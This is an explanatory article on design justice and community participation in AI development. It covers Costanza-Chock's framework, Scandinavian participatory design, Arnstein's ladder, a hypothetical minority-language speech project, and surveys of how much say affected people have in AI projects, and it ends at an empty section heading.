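# Design Justice and Community Partnership in AI Development: Authority, Pay and Shared Decisions

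## What is design justice, and where does it come from?

Advocates of design justice study how designs distribute benefits and burdens across different groups, and they hold that the people a system will affect most should lead its design. The approach covers buildings, posters and public services as well as software. The term comes from the Design Justice Network, a group of designers and community organisers that took shape in Detroit in 2015. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a communications scholar and designer on the network's steering committee, has done much to bring the idea into universities and debates about artificial intelligence.

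*Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) begins with an airport body scanner. In June 2017 Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, was flying home to Boston from Detroit. Before each scan, a security officer has to press a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The software then compares the traveller's outline with a statistical norm for that sex and highlights any differences. Costanza-Chock's groin sets off the alert if the officer presses female, and the chest does if the officer presses male. Either way, a physical search follows. The rules call for an officer of the gender the traveller presents as, so a nonbinary traveller has no true answer to give. That day a male officer called out that he would do the search and came over, but a female colleague stopped him and did it herself, in front of the queue.

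This could happen without anyone intending it, because the buttons, the body-shape data, the alarm software and the staffing rule each assume two sexes and a body to match. This is one traveller's account and gives no rate of false alarms, but a machine with two templates will tend to flag a body that fits neither. The scanner's user, in the ordinary sense, is the officer rather than the traveller, and two coloured buttons are quick and clear for the officer. A manufacturer could therefore test the screen thoroughly with officers and never find the fault.

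### Thirty people in Detroit

The scanner story happened on the way home from the Allied Media Conference, a yearly gathering of media makers and activists. The Design Justice Network had begun at the same conference two years earlier. On 21 June 2015, thirty people came to a workshop there that Una Lee, Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore had planned. According to the network's *Principles for Design Justice*, the booklet that came out of the session, they wanted to distinguish design justice from well-intentioned design, which can also do harm.

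The participants looked at three Detroit projects with a social purpose: a luxury watch company that advertised its local workforce, an economic development organisation, and a winter coat for homeless people that turns into a sleeping bag. For each project, they drew three overlapping circles and sorted the people involved by whether they had taken part in the design, benefited or been harmed. Some people belonged in two circles. Homeless Detroiters got a warm coat, but the group judged that it also helped to keep poverty going by passing for a solution to it. The booklet includes no views from people who had worn the coat, so this judgment is the workshop's own. The three questions are still used, and anyone can ask them about software.

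The network's coordinators reworked the workshop's draft over the following year, revised it again in 2017 and released the current ten principles in 2018. Under two of the network's principles, design should sustain and heal communities, help free them from exploitative systems, and reconnect people with the earth and one another. Three others concern whose judgement counts: the voices of those directly affected should be central, a design's effect on a community matters more than the designer's intentions, and everyone is an expert on their own life and has something to contribute.

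Another three principles describe how to work. Change should grow out of an accountable, accessible and collaborative process rather than arrive all at once at the end. Designers should act as facilitators and share their knowledge and tools with the community. The remaining two principles concern what exists before a project and what stays after it. Designers should first look for what already works locally, honouring traditional and Indigenous knowledge, and should aim for lasting results that the community leads and controls.

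That last demand has the most consequences for people who build AI, and its wording has changed. The 2015 draft called for community ownership of the outcomes, while the 2018 text calls for outcomes that are community-led and community-controlled. More than three hundred people and organisations had adopted the principles when Costanza-Chock finished the book. The count has since passed 2,700, according to *Design Justice Network*, a page from Allied Media Projects, which sponsors the network.

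### The matrix of domination

Costanza-Chock first published the scanner story in a 2018 essay, *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, which warned that AI systems could erase people at the margins through thousands of small daily encounters like the one at the airport. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced the phrase "matrix of domination" in 1990. It means that race, class, gender and other systems of inequality interlock, so the harm a rule or machine does to a person depends on their position in all of them at once. Nearly everyone has some advantages and some disadvantages. At the airport, Costanza-Chock dreaded a humiliating search but, as a white US citizen with a post at MIT, did not fear detention or deportation. A trans traveller without those protections would have had more to fear from the same alarm.

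Collins argues that people experience domination, and resist it, at three levels: in their own lives, in their communities and in institutions. Costanza-Chock gives an example from technology for each. At the personal level, a sign-up form with only two gender options denies some people's identity. At the community level, a platform's moderation rules can protect some groups and leave others exposed. At the institutional level, the US Department of Homeland Security sought software that would sort good immigrants from bad by their social media posts. After protests, the department said the technology could not do this, and planned to pay 180 people to monitor posts manually.

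The closely related idea of intersectionality comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who described in 1989 how Black women sued General Motors for discrimination and lost. The court held that they had no claim specifically as Black women because the company hired both women and Black people, even though the women it hired were white and the Black people were men.

Audits of AI systems can repeat the court's mistake. Suppose an auditor tests a face-analysis system on 100 people from each of four groups, and it makes 1 error on white men, 10 on white women, 10 on Black men and 35 on Black women. The error rate is 22.5 per cent for women overall and 22.5 per cent for Black people overall, so an audit by gender alone or race alone would miss the 35 per cent rate for Black women. Costanza-Chock therefore calls for audits that combine categories such as race and gender, and cites Joy Buolamwini,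 who had to build a new set of test images before she could show that face-analysis systems did best on white men and worst on Black women.

In the 2020 book, Costanza-Chock combines these strands in a provisional definition. Design justice is a framework for analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens between groups, and in particular how it reproduces or challenges the matrix of domination. It is also a community of practice whose members want a fairer distribution, a meaningful part in design decisions for the people concerned, and recognition for design traditions that professionals overlook, including Indigenous and diasporic ones. An earlier version of the definition, in a conference paper with the same main title, *Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2018), referred to a growing social movement instead of a community of practice.

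Design justice is therefore both an analytical framework and a political commitment, and a reader can adopt the first without the second. An auditor could, for example, chart who gains and who loses from a hiring tool and stop there. Costanza-Chock goes further for two reasons. The ethical reason is that communities ought to have democratic control over design at every stage. The practical reason is that design that follows the principles will work better for everybody. Product tests could refute only the practical claim, which the book supports more with reasoning than with measurements. Costanza-Chock argues that people with lived experience of a problem, meaning knowledge from being in the situation themselves, will think of things that outsiders miss. That is plausible, but Costanza-Chock also reports that no study had compared imagining diverse users with including such users on the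 design team.

### Unions, cardboard and the UTOPIA project

The demand that people help design the tools they live with is much older than the Design Justice Network. Stewart-Halevy's *News from Nowhere* dates its Scandinavian form to 1970, when computer scientists, social researchers and off-duty workers began to study the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories. Pelle Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* describes the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union as the pioneers. Ehn led the project that made the approach famous.

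That project was UTOPIA, a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from a skilled worker's point of view. It began in 1981 on the initiative of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, when computers were replacing the manual typesetting and page make-up of newspapers. In *Designing Democracy*, Lundin (2005) explains that unions had until then bargained over the effects of machines that employers had already chosen. They had found that those machines left little room for what they wanted, so they decided to develop their own technology.

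*Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes how typographers and researchers worked side by side in a Stockholm laboratory. The team built mock-ups from cheap materials, including wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus. The typographers simulated laying out pages on them, so they could work out what they needed by doing the job, long before a finished system existed. The team wrote requirements for a page and image system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing, and studied a pilot of the image part at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. In 1983 the project also published specifications that workers used in collective bargaining as a guide to what to demand of new equipment.

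UTOPIA achieved less as industrial reform. In 2000, Bødker and colleagues conceded that production had not changed at the time. Management opposed the union's ideas about work, the union opposed management's technology, and the work became no more rewarding. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than those in English-speaking countries, but strong unions might explain that even without the project.

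The typographers' say came from a powerful union, a 1976 law that gave employees a right to take part in company decisions, and a levy on all employers that funded the research centre housing the laboratory, not from the cardboard mock-ups. The methods spread around the world without these supports. Bødker and colleagues wrote that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". Costanza-Chock argues that in the United States, participatory design has at worst shrunk to a way of collecting product ideas. Costanza-Chock calls such design extractive because the community supplies the raw material and most of the money and credit goes elsewhere.

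### Arnstein's ladder

Design justice borrows its scale for measuring participation from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who devised the scale, had been a caseworker in the juvenile courts and had fought segregation in hospitals before she joined the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. There she worked on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods that called for "widespread citizen participation" without defining it. Her scale grew out of a technical bulletin for that programme, according to the American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which summarises the planner John Gaber's research on her life.

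Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result.

| Rung | Arnstein's group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials stage participation in order to "educate" people or win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials treat the participants as the problem and try to "cure" them |
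| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell people about a plan, often too late for them to affect it |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions, with no assurance that they will act on them |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few handpicked residents get a seat and some influence, but officials keep the decision |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions |
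| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold the deciding say over a plan or programme |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the programme themselves |

The most important divide on Arnstein's ladder is between placation and partnership. Below partnership, people may speak and officials may listen, but nothing obliges the officials to change the plan. Arnstein accepted that consultation can be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but she called it a sham on its own. By consultation she meant surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings, which are all still common ways of finding out what people think. She illustrated the point with a French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" but ends with "They profit" instead of "They participate".

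Arnstein meant her ladder to be provocative, and it simplifies. It ranks how much power citizens hold without showing which citizens hold it, and it places a whole project on a single rung. Costanza-Chock instead draws participation as a wave that rises and falls over the phases of a design. For example, a city might merely inform tenants that it will build a housing chatbot, then invite them to help design its screens as partners. Costanza-Chock judges that very few projects keep the community in control from beginning to end.

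### How design justice differs from its neighbours

User-centred and human-centred design both aim to fit products to the people who use them. Designers observe users, interview them and test prototypes on them, and consultancies such as IDEO sell the method to companies and governments. The professionals stay in charge, and they often work with stand-ins for real people, such as the persona, a fictional user invented by the team. Costanza-Chock objects that a persona may contain only the team's own assumptions, and gives disability simulation as a cautionary example. In one such exercise, a designer without a disability spends some time in a wheelchair. The designer lacks the skills that wheelchair users develop, so the exercise exaggerates what wheelchair users cannot do. It also leads the team to focus on fixing bodies, when users might prefer to change the building.

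Participatory design involves users in the design process, but in many versions the designers still decide whom to invite and what to discuss, and they make the main choices. Advocates of design justice want the most affected people to lead and to own the results. They also think designers should begin by asking what a community is already working on and offering to help, instead of recruiting its members for a project someone else has defined. Their concern extends beyond users to anyone a system acts on, such as the traveller in the scanner.

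Participatory design and design justice overlap. UTOPIA, which was openly political and had union backing, is closer to design justice than to many later projects called participatory. The typographers also had an organisation that could represent them, which few communities facing an AI system have.

### The network and Costanza-Chock today

Costanza-Chock has left MIT and is head of research and sensemaking at the organisation One Project and a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the speaker biography for Socialism 2026. In 2024 the Design Justice Network ran workshops in Detroit, Cape Town and other cities on subjects that included alternatives to AI, according to its *2024 End of Year Update To all Members & Signatories* (2024). In 2025 it joined a series on design justice and AI organised by universities on four continents.

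The Design Justice Network remains small. It reported in its winter update that it ended 2025 with about $103,000 in its accounts (Design Justice Network, 2026). It gave $50,000 to a learning community for designers run by And Also Too, the studio of its co-founder Una Lee, and smaller sums to local groups, including mutual aid networks in Chicago. In the summer of 2026 it began a series of online talks on design justice outside the United States, starting with a mapping project from Lebanon. Its steering committee has fallen out with some of its former members and contractors, and has been consulting the network's local groups about a structure to replace the committee.

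## What does design justice ask of an AI developer?

The second chapter of Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice*, named after the disability activists' slogan "Nothing about us without us", makes three demands on anyone who designs technology. Inclusion means that people with direct experience of a problem work on the design. Accountability means that the people most affected lead the work and have concrete ways to hold the designers to their decisions. Ownership means that the community materially owns the process and whatever it produces. An AI developer could meet the first demand by putting ten residents on a project team, yet remain free to overrule them. It could also let the residents decide every detail of the design and still keep the model and the income.

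### Why hiring is not enough

Technology companies often promise to hire a more diverse staff when they learn they have left people out. Costanza-Chock supports such hiring. When the book came out, women held 26 per cent of US technology jobs, and Black women held 3 per cent of programming jobs. But Costanza-Chock doubts that a workforce that matched the population would make very different products.

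Research that Costanza-Chock cites found that designers, even in diverse teams, tend to imagine a user from the dominant group unless someone specifies the user's gender, race, language and so on. In the United States that means a white, college-educated man with a smartphone and broadband. The product suits other people badly, so they use it less, and the next round of user research includes few of them. The same can happen in AI. If a voice assistant mishears a regional accent, people with that accent will give up on it, and the developer will collect few recordings of them for the next version.

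Financial incentives push in the same direction. Eric von Hippel, a management professor at MIT, has shown that companies gain by selling one product to as many customers as possible, even when some need a different one. Even a team fully representative of its users would face that pressure. Costanza-Chock's example is the dating app Tinder, which in 2016 let users display a wider range of gender identities but still sorted everyone into men and women when searching for matches.

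Managers also have a commercial reason to want diverse staff, which has little to do with justice. The consultancy McKinsey reported that companies in the top quarter for racial diversity were 35 per cent more likely to earn returns above the national median. This is a correlation, and profitable companies may find it easier to recruit widely. Either way, a company can pursue diversity for profit without giving anyone outside it a say. Costanza-Chock told Baker and Bunting in *Collaborative Book Review* in 2022 that Big Tech could become diverse, keep its present goals and go on wrecking the planet.

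### Stand-ins for absent people

Many designers agree that affected people should take part but think it impractical, so they look for substitutes. Costanza-Chock calls these stand-in strategies, and counts focus groups, ethnographic observation and much so-called participatory design among them. Real people attend focus groups, but they usually answer questions the team has chosen, and the team then takes a summary of their views into meetings the participants do not attend.

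Costanza-Chock sees some value in personas because they help a team remember whom a product is for. They may be useful if community members write them or the team bases them on careful research, but often the team makes them up or gets them from a website that generates them at random. Costanza-Chock could find no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory products, and reports that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, has discredited disability simulation.

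Large language models have since made stand-ins much cheaper. In *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025), designers talk with a persona played by a language model. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reviews earlier work on how well such models imitate people, in which some researchers found that the answers matched human patterns and others found systematic failures. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites evidence that generated personas can seem informative and consistent while relying on stereotypes.

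Some of the people who build these tools share the worry. *PerceptUI* (2026), which presents a system of simulated users for testing interfaces, warns that such users should not replace human participation and could further marginalize underrepresented groups. In *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a language model drafts an account of how someone might use an interface, and designers can inspect and edit the account. The model does not speak as a neurodivergent person.

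Better models may simulate users without stereotyping them, but that would address only half of Costanza-Chock's objection. Even if a model predicted a community's answers perfectly, the developer would still make every decision, and the simulated users could not turn the project down or ask for a share of it.

### When consultation takes more than it gives

Design workshops with real people can also be extractive. Some companies run them with potential customers to collect ideas, which they turn into products and sell back to the same people. More often the designers mean well. Costanza-Chock admits that the workshops can be fun for everybody and can leave community members feeling empowered, but that does not make them less extractive.

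Participants in a design discussion also differ in power. Costanza-Chock draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who warned that workers may not speak frankly in front of their managers, and that engineers can steer a discussion simply by being the experts. A developer could therefore learn very little from participants' agreement.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that a project must define participation in terms of power. An invitation to "engage" is too vague, because many engagements go no further than informing or consultation on Arnstein's ladder. *AMINA* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI assistant for nonprofits that serve immigrants. Its designers used co-design, in which designers and future users work on a system together, to give the nonprofits' staff authority over the design as well as to learn what they needed. The term "co-design" covers both purposes, so a developer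 who reports only that it used co-design has not said who made the decisions.

Costanza-Chock asks for more than shared meetings. A typical project on gentrification would bring together long-standing tenants, newcomers, landlords, property developers and city officials, and look for something they could all accept. A design justice project might listen to all of them during its research, but organisations representing the people facing displacement would then lead the work.

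Design justice is a lot to ask of a company. Suppose a firm sells landlords software that scores rental applicants. Costanza-Chock's approach would have the firm take direction from a tenants' organisation, although the landlords pay for the software. A public agency or a charity could do that more easily. For any project, Costanza-Chock recommends a signed agreement, in plain language, on who decides, who owns the result and who maintains it.

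### Two reasons, and how far each one reaches

Costanza-Chock's ethical reason for this is that communities ought to control design, whatever the effect on the product's quality. Costanza-Chock also gives a practical reason based on quality, writing that community members' knowledge is "sure to produce" ideas that an outsider would be extremely unlikely to have.

According to von Hippel's research, users often adapt products themselves because they know their own needs in detail and explaining them to a manufacturer takes time and effort. Costanza-Chock adds that explaining gets harder as the social distance between user and designer grows. Mobile phone customers in Kenya, for example, adapted prepaid airtime cards to pay one another by texting the card numbers. The phone companies noticed and launched mobile payment services.

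The Kenyan case supports the claim that users think of things that companies do not. It also shows that a company can pick up users' ideas by watching them, without giving them any control. So the practical reason is a good argument for inclusion and a weaker one for accountability, and it has little bearing on ownership. A developer who accepts only the practical reason could consistently stop at inclusion. The case for ownership rests mainly on the ethical reason.

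### What 188 practitioners said

Costanza-Chock's main evidence in the chapter comes from *#MoreThanCode* (Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues, 2018), a study of people in the United States who work with technology for social justice or the public interest. Between 2016 and 2018 the team interviewed 109 people and held eleven focus groups with another 79. According to the Tech for Social Justice Project's *Executive Summary*, 121 of them filled in a questionnaire about themselves. About half of those worked for nonprofits, a quarter for companies or cooperatives, and most of the rest for government, foundations or universities.

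More than half of the participants said projects must involve the communities they are meant to serve, early on and throughout. Many gave failed projects as examples. One user researcher recalled an iPad self-assessment tool for elderly people that "completely failed", while a printed brochure did much better. A funder had paid for a tool to help low-paid workers claim a tax credit. Many people used the English version, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese versions, and the funder did not know why.

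Costanza-Chock and colleagues drew five recommendations from the study:

- Design with communities from the start, and set up concrete ways for them to hold the project to account.
- Stop treating technology as a cure-all, and be open about the values behind a project.
- Publish figures on the diversity of staff and leaders, with dated targets.
- Recognise and hire for roles other than software developer, such as researcher, community manager or facilitator.
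- Fund cooperatives, collectives and informal networks as well as start-ups, government offices and nonprofits.

Some of the detailed advice under the first recommendation is about funding. Funders would ask applicants for a community accountability plan, much as some ask for an impact assessment, and would pay to maintain proven tools as well as to pilot new ones. They would also stop "parachuting", or sending outside technologists into a community for a quick fix. The team adds that the most pressing problems usually need no new technology.

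The study is better at showing how projects go wrong than how often they do. According to the Tech for Social Justice Project's *Methodology*, partners, advisers and team members nominated 28 of the interviewees, and the interviewers then asked each person to recommend others. People found in this way are likely to share opinions. They were also mostly practitioners, so the study provides less evidence of what the users of their tools thought. Participants had no common measure of success, and nobody compared community-led projects with similar projects that designers led alone. The study is also not independent support for the book, since Costanza-Chock was lead author of both.

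### Who says what the problem is

Costanza-Chock wants community members to take part when a team defines its problem, and objects to the common habit of inviting them only to suggest ideas or test a prototype. By then, the definition has already ruled out most of the possible answers.

The book's example comes from 18F, an office that helped US government agencies build digital services. Its product design guide included a sample problem in which unemployment was high, the new jobs needed skilled workers, and prospective students lacked information about what a degree was worth and which college to choose. A team that starts from this description will probably build an information service, and today it might well build a chatbot. Costanza-Chock points out that cost keeps many people out of college, as does having attended underfunded and heavily policed schools. A student who dropped out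 because of fees would be unlikely to describe the problem as a lack of information.

One person interviewed for *#MoreThanCode* had volunteered on a project for tenants whose landlords had turned off the heating. The nonprofit in charge assumed that tenants with evidence could win in housing court, but the volunteer came to think that a lack of evidence was not what held them back. The organisers who worked with these tenants every day could have told the nonprofit this, but it had no close ties to them.

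Designers who let communities define the problem can still face hard choices. Costanza-Chock describes a British university team that was designing a toilet for Indian cities and found that many people in Ahmedabad wanted one to sit on, although squatting is healthier. A designer could campaign for squat toilets or respect the choice. Costanza-Chock says this tension may be unresolvable. AI developers could face a similar tension if a community asked for a system that the developers believed would harm it.

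### "Do not build it"

A community that may decide only how to build a system has no say in the most important decision, which is whether to build it. In a 2019 talk, published by Public Books as *Designing AI with Justice*, Costanza-Chock described how more than 180 residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn opposed their landlord's plan to put a face-recognition lock on the building. A developer might have offered to improve the lock by making it equally accurate for every skin colour, but the residents did not want a face-recognition lock at all.

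Costanza-Chock said in the same talk that a designer should not give up on machine learning. But refusal has to be one of the possible outcomes. Costanza-Chock and colleagues suggest community design boards, which would ask of each project "Do we really need this?" and what good and harm it might do.

Advocates of design justice want a community's "no" to count as a reason not to build an AI system, or to stop building one. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, distinguish non-development, deciding not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, deciding to stop building or using one. They reviewed published sources, collected real cases and surveyed practitioners, and grouped the causes under six headings: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development difficulties, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and law. Many of the actual decisions had little to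 do with ethics. Developers already drop projects because the data are poor or the costs too high, so they can hardly object that dropping one is impossible.

Employees have sometimes had that kind of influence. More than four thousand people at Google campaigned against Project Maven, a contract to develop image recognition for military drones, and in June 2018 the company said it would drop the project. They could put pressure on Google because they worked there, but people living where the drones flew had no such influence over the company.

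Individuals also refuse in smaller ways. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes an AI tool for writing business plans at a small business centre, where 30 of 48 users agreed to let the researchers collect their data. Some users also declined to use AI for particular tasks. Each user could opt out, but that did not stop the tool. A community veto would have to be a collective decision that binds the developer.

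### From the first idea to the off switch

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) turns these principles into a procedure for AI projects. Citizens, subject experts and technologists would decide together through five phases: framing the problem, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. Communities would hold veto rights along the way, and a citizens' assembly or standing committee could recommend that the developer suspend or retire the system. Such a recommendation is weaker than a veto, and it counts only as consultation on Arnstein's ladder unless the developer has to act on it.

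Mushkani and colleagues based their plan for sharing authority with citizens on a literature review and four workshops with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil society advocates in Montréal. They acknowledge that no lay citizens took part, an awkward gap given the plan's purpose, and that nobody had yet tried the procedure on a real system.

Developers commonly divide the work into more stages than this. At each of the eight stages below, the same people could be either data sources or partners.

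| Stage | What a developer asks of a data source | What a partner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Nothing, or an opinion on a product the developer has already picked | Which problem matters, and whether AI should have any part in solving it |
| Collecting data | Recordings, texts or images, and a signature on a consent form | What the developer may collect, from whom and for which uses, and what stays private |
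| Labelling | Hours of work under the developer's instructions | What the categories mean, and who settles disagreements |
| Training | Nothing | Which errors matter most, and whether the data may also train other models |
| Evaluation | Test sessions and satisfaction ratings | Which groups to test separately, and what result counts as a failure |
| Release | Help with publicity and finding users | Whether the system goes out, to whom, and which uses remain off limits |
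| Maintenance | Bug reports and more data | When to audit, change or pause the system, and who answers complaints |
| Retirement | Nothing | When to switch the system off, and what happens to the data and the model |

A developer cannot collect or label data without the people who supply it, but it can choose the problem, train the model and shut the system down without the community's help. It is therefore likely to forget the community at those three points.

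A partnership can work without everyone voting on everything. In response to the common complaint about "design by committee", Costanza-Chock says that a good team delegates specialised work to the people who are good at it. On a speech project, engineers could still choose the network architecture and training schedule, while the partners would decide what the model is for and how good it has to be.

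### A worked example: speech recognition for a minority language

The following case is hypothetical. A company wants to build speech recognition for a language with 60,000 speakers, most of them on the coast and the rest inland, where the dialect differs. It approaches the speakers' association, which coastal members run. Scoring each stage on Arnstein's ladder, as Costanza-Chock's wave diagram does, gives this:

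| Stage | What happens in the hypothetical project | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The company decides on a voice assistant, then tells the association | 3, informing |
| Collecting data | The two sides negotiate the consent form and agree to leave out funeral songs | 6, partnership |
| Labelling | The association hires the transcribers and has the final say on spelling | 7, delegated power |
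| Training | The company reports afterwards that it also used the recordings in a larger multilingual model | 3, informing |
| Evaluation | Fifty speakers try the system and fill in a survey | 4, consultation |
| Release | Two association members join a launch panel of nine, which the company can overrule | 5, placation |
| Maintenance | Users can send comments through a form | 4, consultation |
| Retirement | The company may close the service after thirty days' notice | 3, informing |

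The line starts low, peaks while the company needs voices and transcribers, and falls again afterwards. Only two of the eight stages reach partnership. An average score of about 4.4 would not mean much, because Arnstein's rungs are ranks rather than amounts, and control over spelling does not make up for having no say in when the service closes. The company could call the project a community collaboration and truthfully cite the middle stages as evidence.

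To give the association more say at the start, the company would have to visit before it had a product in mind. The association might then ask for something else, such as a searchable archive of old radio broadcasts or a better keyboard, or it might ask the company to leave the language alone.

The diagram shows who had power but not the results. For those, Costanza-Chock turns to three questions from the Design Justice Network's second booklet: who took part in the design, who benefited and who was harmed?

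In the hypothetical project, the company's engineers, the association and the transcribers took part, but inland speakers hardly did. The company benefited from both the voice assistant and the multilingual model, while coastal speakers gained a service in their own language and the transcribers earned wages.

Harm is harder to see, because it can reach people who never chose to use the system. Suppose the system mishears 8 per cent of words in coastal speech and 28 per cent in inland speech. If 80 per cent of the test recordings are coastal and the rest inland, the overall error rate is 12 per cent, which the company might think good enough. If a regional clinic then buys the system to answer its telephones, inland patients who ring for an appointment will have more than one word in four misheard.

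A higher score on the ladder would not necessarily have protected the inland patients. If the association had controlled the release and had wanted the clinic's telephone line as much as the company did, the project would have been at rung 7 or 8 for that stage, and the patients would have had the same trouble with their calls.

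## How much say do affected communities have in AI projects today?

In most AI projects that researchers have examined, affected people give opinions but developers make the decisions. Researchers use "participatory AI" for any involvement of affected people or other stakeholders in building or governing a system, so you can't tell from the term who decided what. Since 2023, several teams have studied who makes the decisions, some by reading published projects and others by questioning the people who build AI.

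### Inside companies

Public bodies and charities have long urged companies to share power. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them companies, and found that 26 of these organisations recommended involving stakeholders partly to shift decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking each about one system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

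In the survey, 58 per cent of practitioners had involved typical end users and 23 per cent had involved outside subject experts. While 32 per cent said their system affected people who do not use it, only 11 per cent had involved such people. Similarly, 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public. So at least about two-thirds of the practitioners whose systems affected non-users had not involved them, and at least about six in seven of those whose systems affected the public had not involved the public.

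Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. The test could have missed a real difference, though, because 11 per cent of 130 is only about 14 people.

Outsiders mostly became involved late, to try out a prototype (42 per cent) or test the product's usability (41 per cent). None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its future users or the people it would affect. Nearly all said their own or a customer's management had set the objectives, and only three had used outside opinions to check whether those objectives were worth pursuing.

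The survey's recruitment is a weakness. Kallina and colleagues found 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the team relied on screening questions. The interviewees had volunteered and seemed keener on participation than most, which may have led them to judge their employers more harshly.

### In published projects

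In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research articles, mostly from computing conferences, that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. They distinguished four modes of participation, in which a team consults people about their preferences, includes them in discussing options it has already set, collaborates with them on designs, or lets them own the process and its outcome.

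Most projects only consulted participants. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose. Eight let them comment on the model itself, such as which data it should consider or how high a score should trigger a decision. No project let participants rule out AI, partly because Delgado and colleagues had searched for AI projects. Project leaders chose most or all of the participants in 74 of the 80. Sixty-eight projects gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did so only once. Three involved community members from beginning to end.

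Some participants did not belong to the affected group. Teachers played the part of children in the design of a robot, and actors played patients for a health counselling chatbot. Other teams asked people to train a model on their preferences, then let the model vote for them. One researcher who did this for a resource allocation system found that people's priorities changed during the exercise. At first they wanted resources nearby, but comparing cases led them to think about other people's poverty. A model trained on their first answers would have kept voting according to priorities they no longer held.

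Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, which used Arnstein's ladder to classify recent scholarship. Most of the work informed or consulted people, and little of it made them partners or delegated control to them. They also found that papers were often unclear about how much power participants had. Any count of participation based on papers therefore depends on how clearly and how generously researchers describe their own projects.

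### Who gets invited

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied an earlier step, recruitment, because people whom a team never contacts cannot influence it. They collected 37 projects from previous reviews, conferences and searches, and stopped when further projects added no new kinds of recruitment. The projects were varied, including an electronic farm market in Uganda, tools for auditing the algorithms that manage workers, and ImageNet, the huge set of labelled photographs that researchers used to train early image-recognition systems.

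Many projects recruited several groups. Twenty-four recruited people who would use the system to make decisions, 23 recruited people who supplied or labelled data, and only 14 recruited people whom the decisions would be about. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did in five. In four more, there was no clear line between researchers and participants, and in six, the papers did not make clear who started the recruitment for at least one group.

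Projects most often found participants through an organisation such as a charity, university or advocacy group (22 projects). Social media, advertisements and online platforms came next (17), followed by personal networks (10) and events (6). Each route leaves some people out. Recruiting through a charity, for example, tends to miss people who avoid charities.

Kim and colleagues also scored power on the four-mode scale. Ten of the 37 projects appear under "own", whereas the earlier review found that community members had taken part throughout in three of 80. Comparing these figures doesn't show progress, because the two measures differ and the team picked its projects for variety. Some projects also appear under several modes. The worker audit counts as including, collaborating and owning, presumably because different people had different roles in it.

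Only 17 of the 37 projects documented how they had recruited every group. Authors may leave out names to protect privacy, but many also didn't explain why they had invited some people and not others. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which influence counts as participation only if it is documented and someone can link it to a change in the system or its governance.

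### Why the newest count looks better

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a larger and more recent collection, gives a much more encouraging picture. It maps 131 projects, 95 of them from an earlier review by Magaña and Shilton. Of the 131, 39 were community-led, 26 used co-design, 22 involved participatory governance and only six were public consultations. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects.

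The difference comes largely from the inclusion criteria. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed some way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. Projects that merely tested a system on users did not qualify. The 2023 review included articles that reported using participatory techniques, however little say the participants had. Mushkani's 131 projects also include public registers in which a city lists the algorithms it uses and takes comments. Counting these as influence is generous, since *The urban right to AI* places transparency reports that create no enforceable rights in the tokenistic middle of Arnstein's ladder.

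Mushkani warns that the map does not include every project. The searches were mainly in English and German, so a small local project with no website in either language was unlikely to be included. Just four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the projects.

The two collections can still be compared by stage. A project can count at more than one.

| Stage at which people took part | Kim and colleagues (37 projects) | Mushkani (131 projects) |
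|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 8 | 85 |
| Collecting or preparing data | 10 | 37 |
| Designing and training the model | 5 | 16 for training, 9 for model development |
| Deploying and monitoring the system | 11 | 33 for deployment, 57 for evaluation, 72 for governance |
| All stages | 11 | No such category |

They disagree widely about the first stage but agree that few outsiders take part while developers build the model, which is when the team decides which kinds of error matter most.

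### Work, consultation and justice

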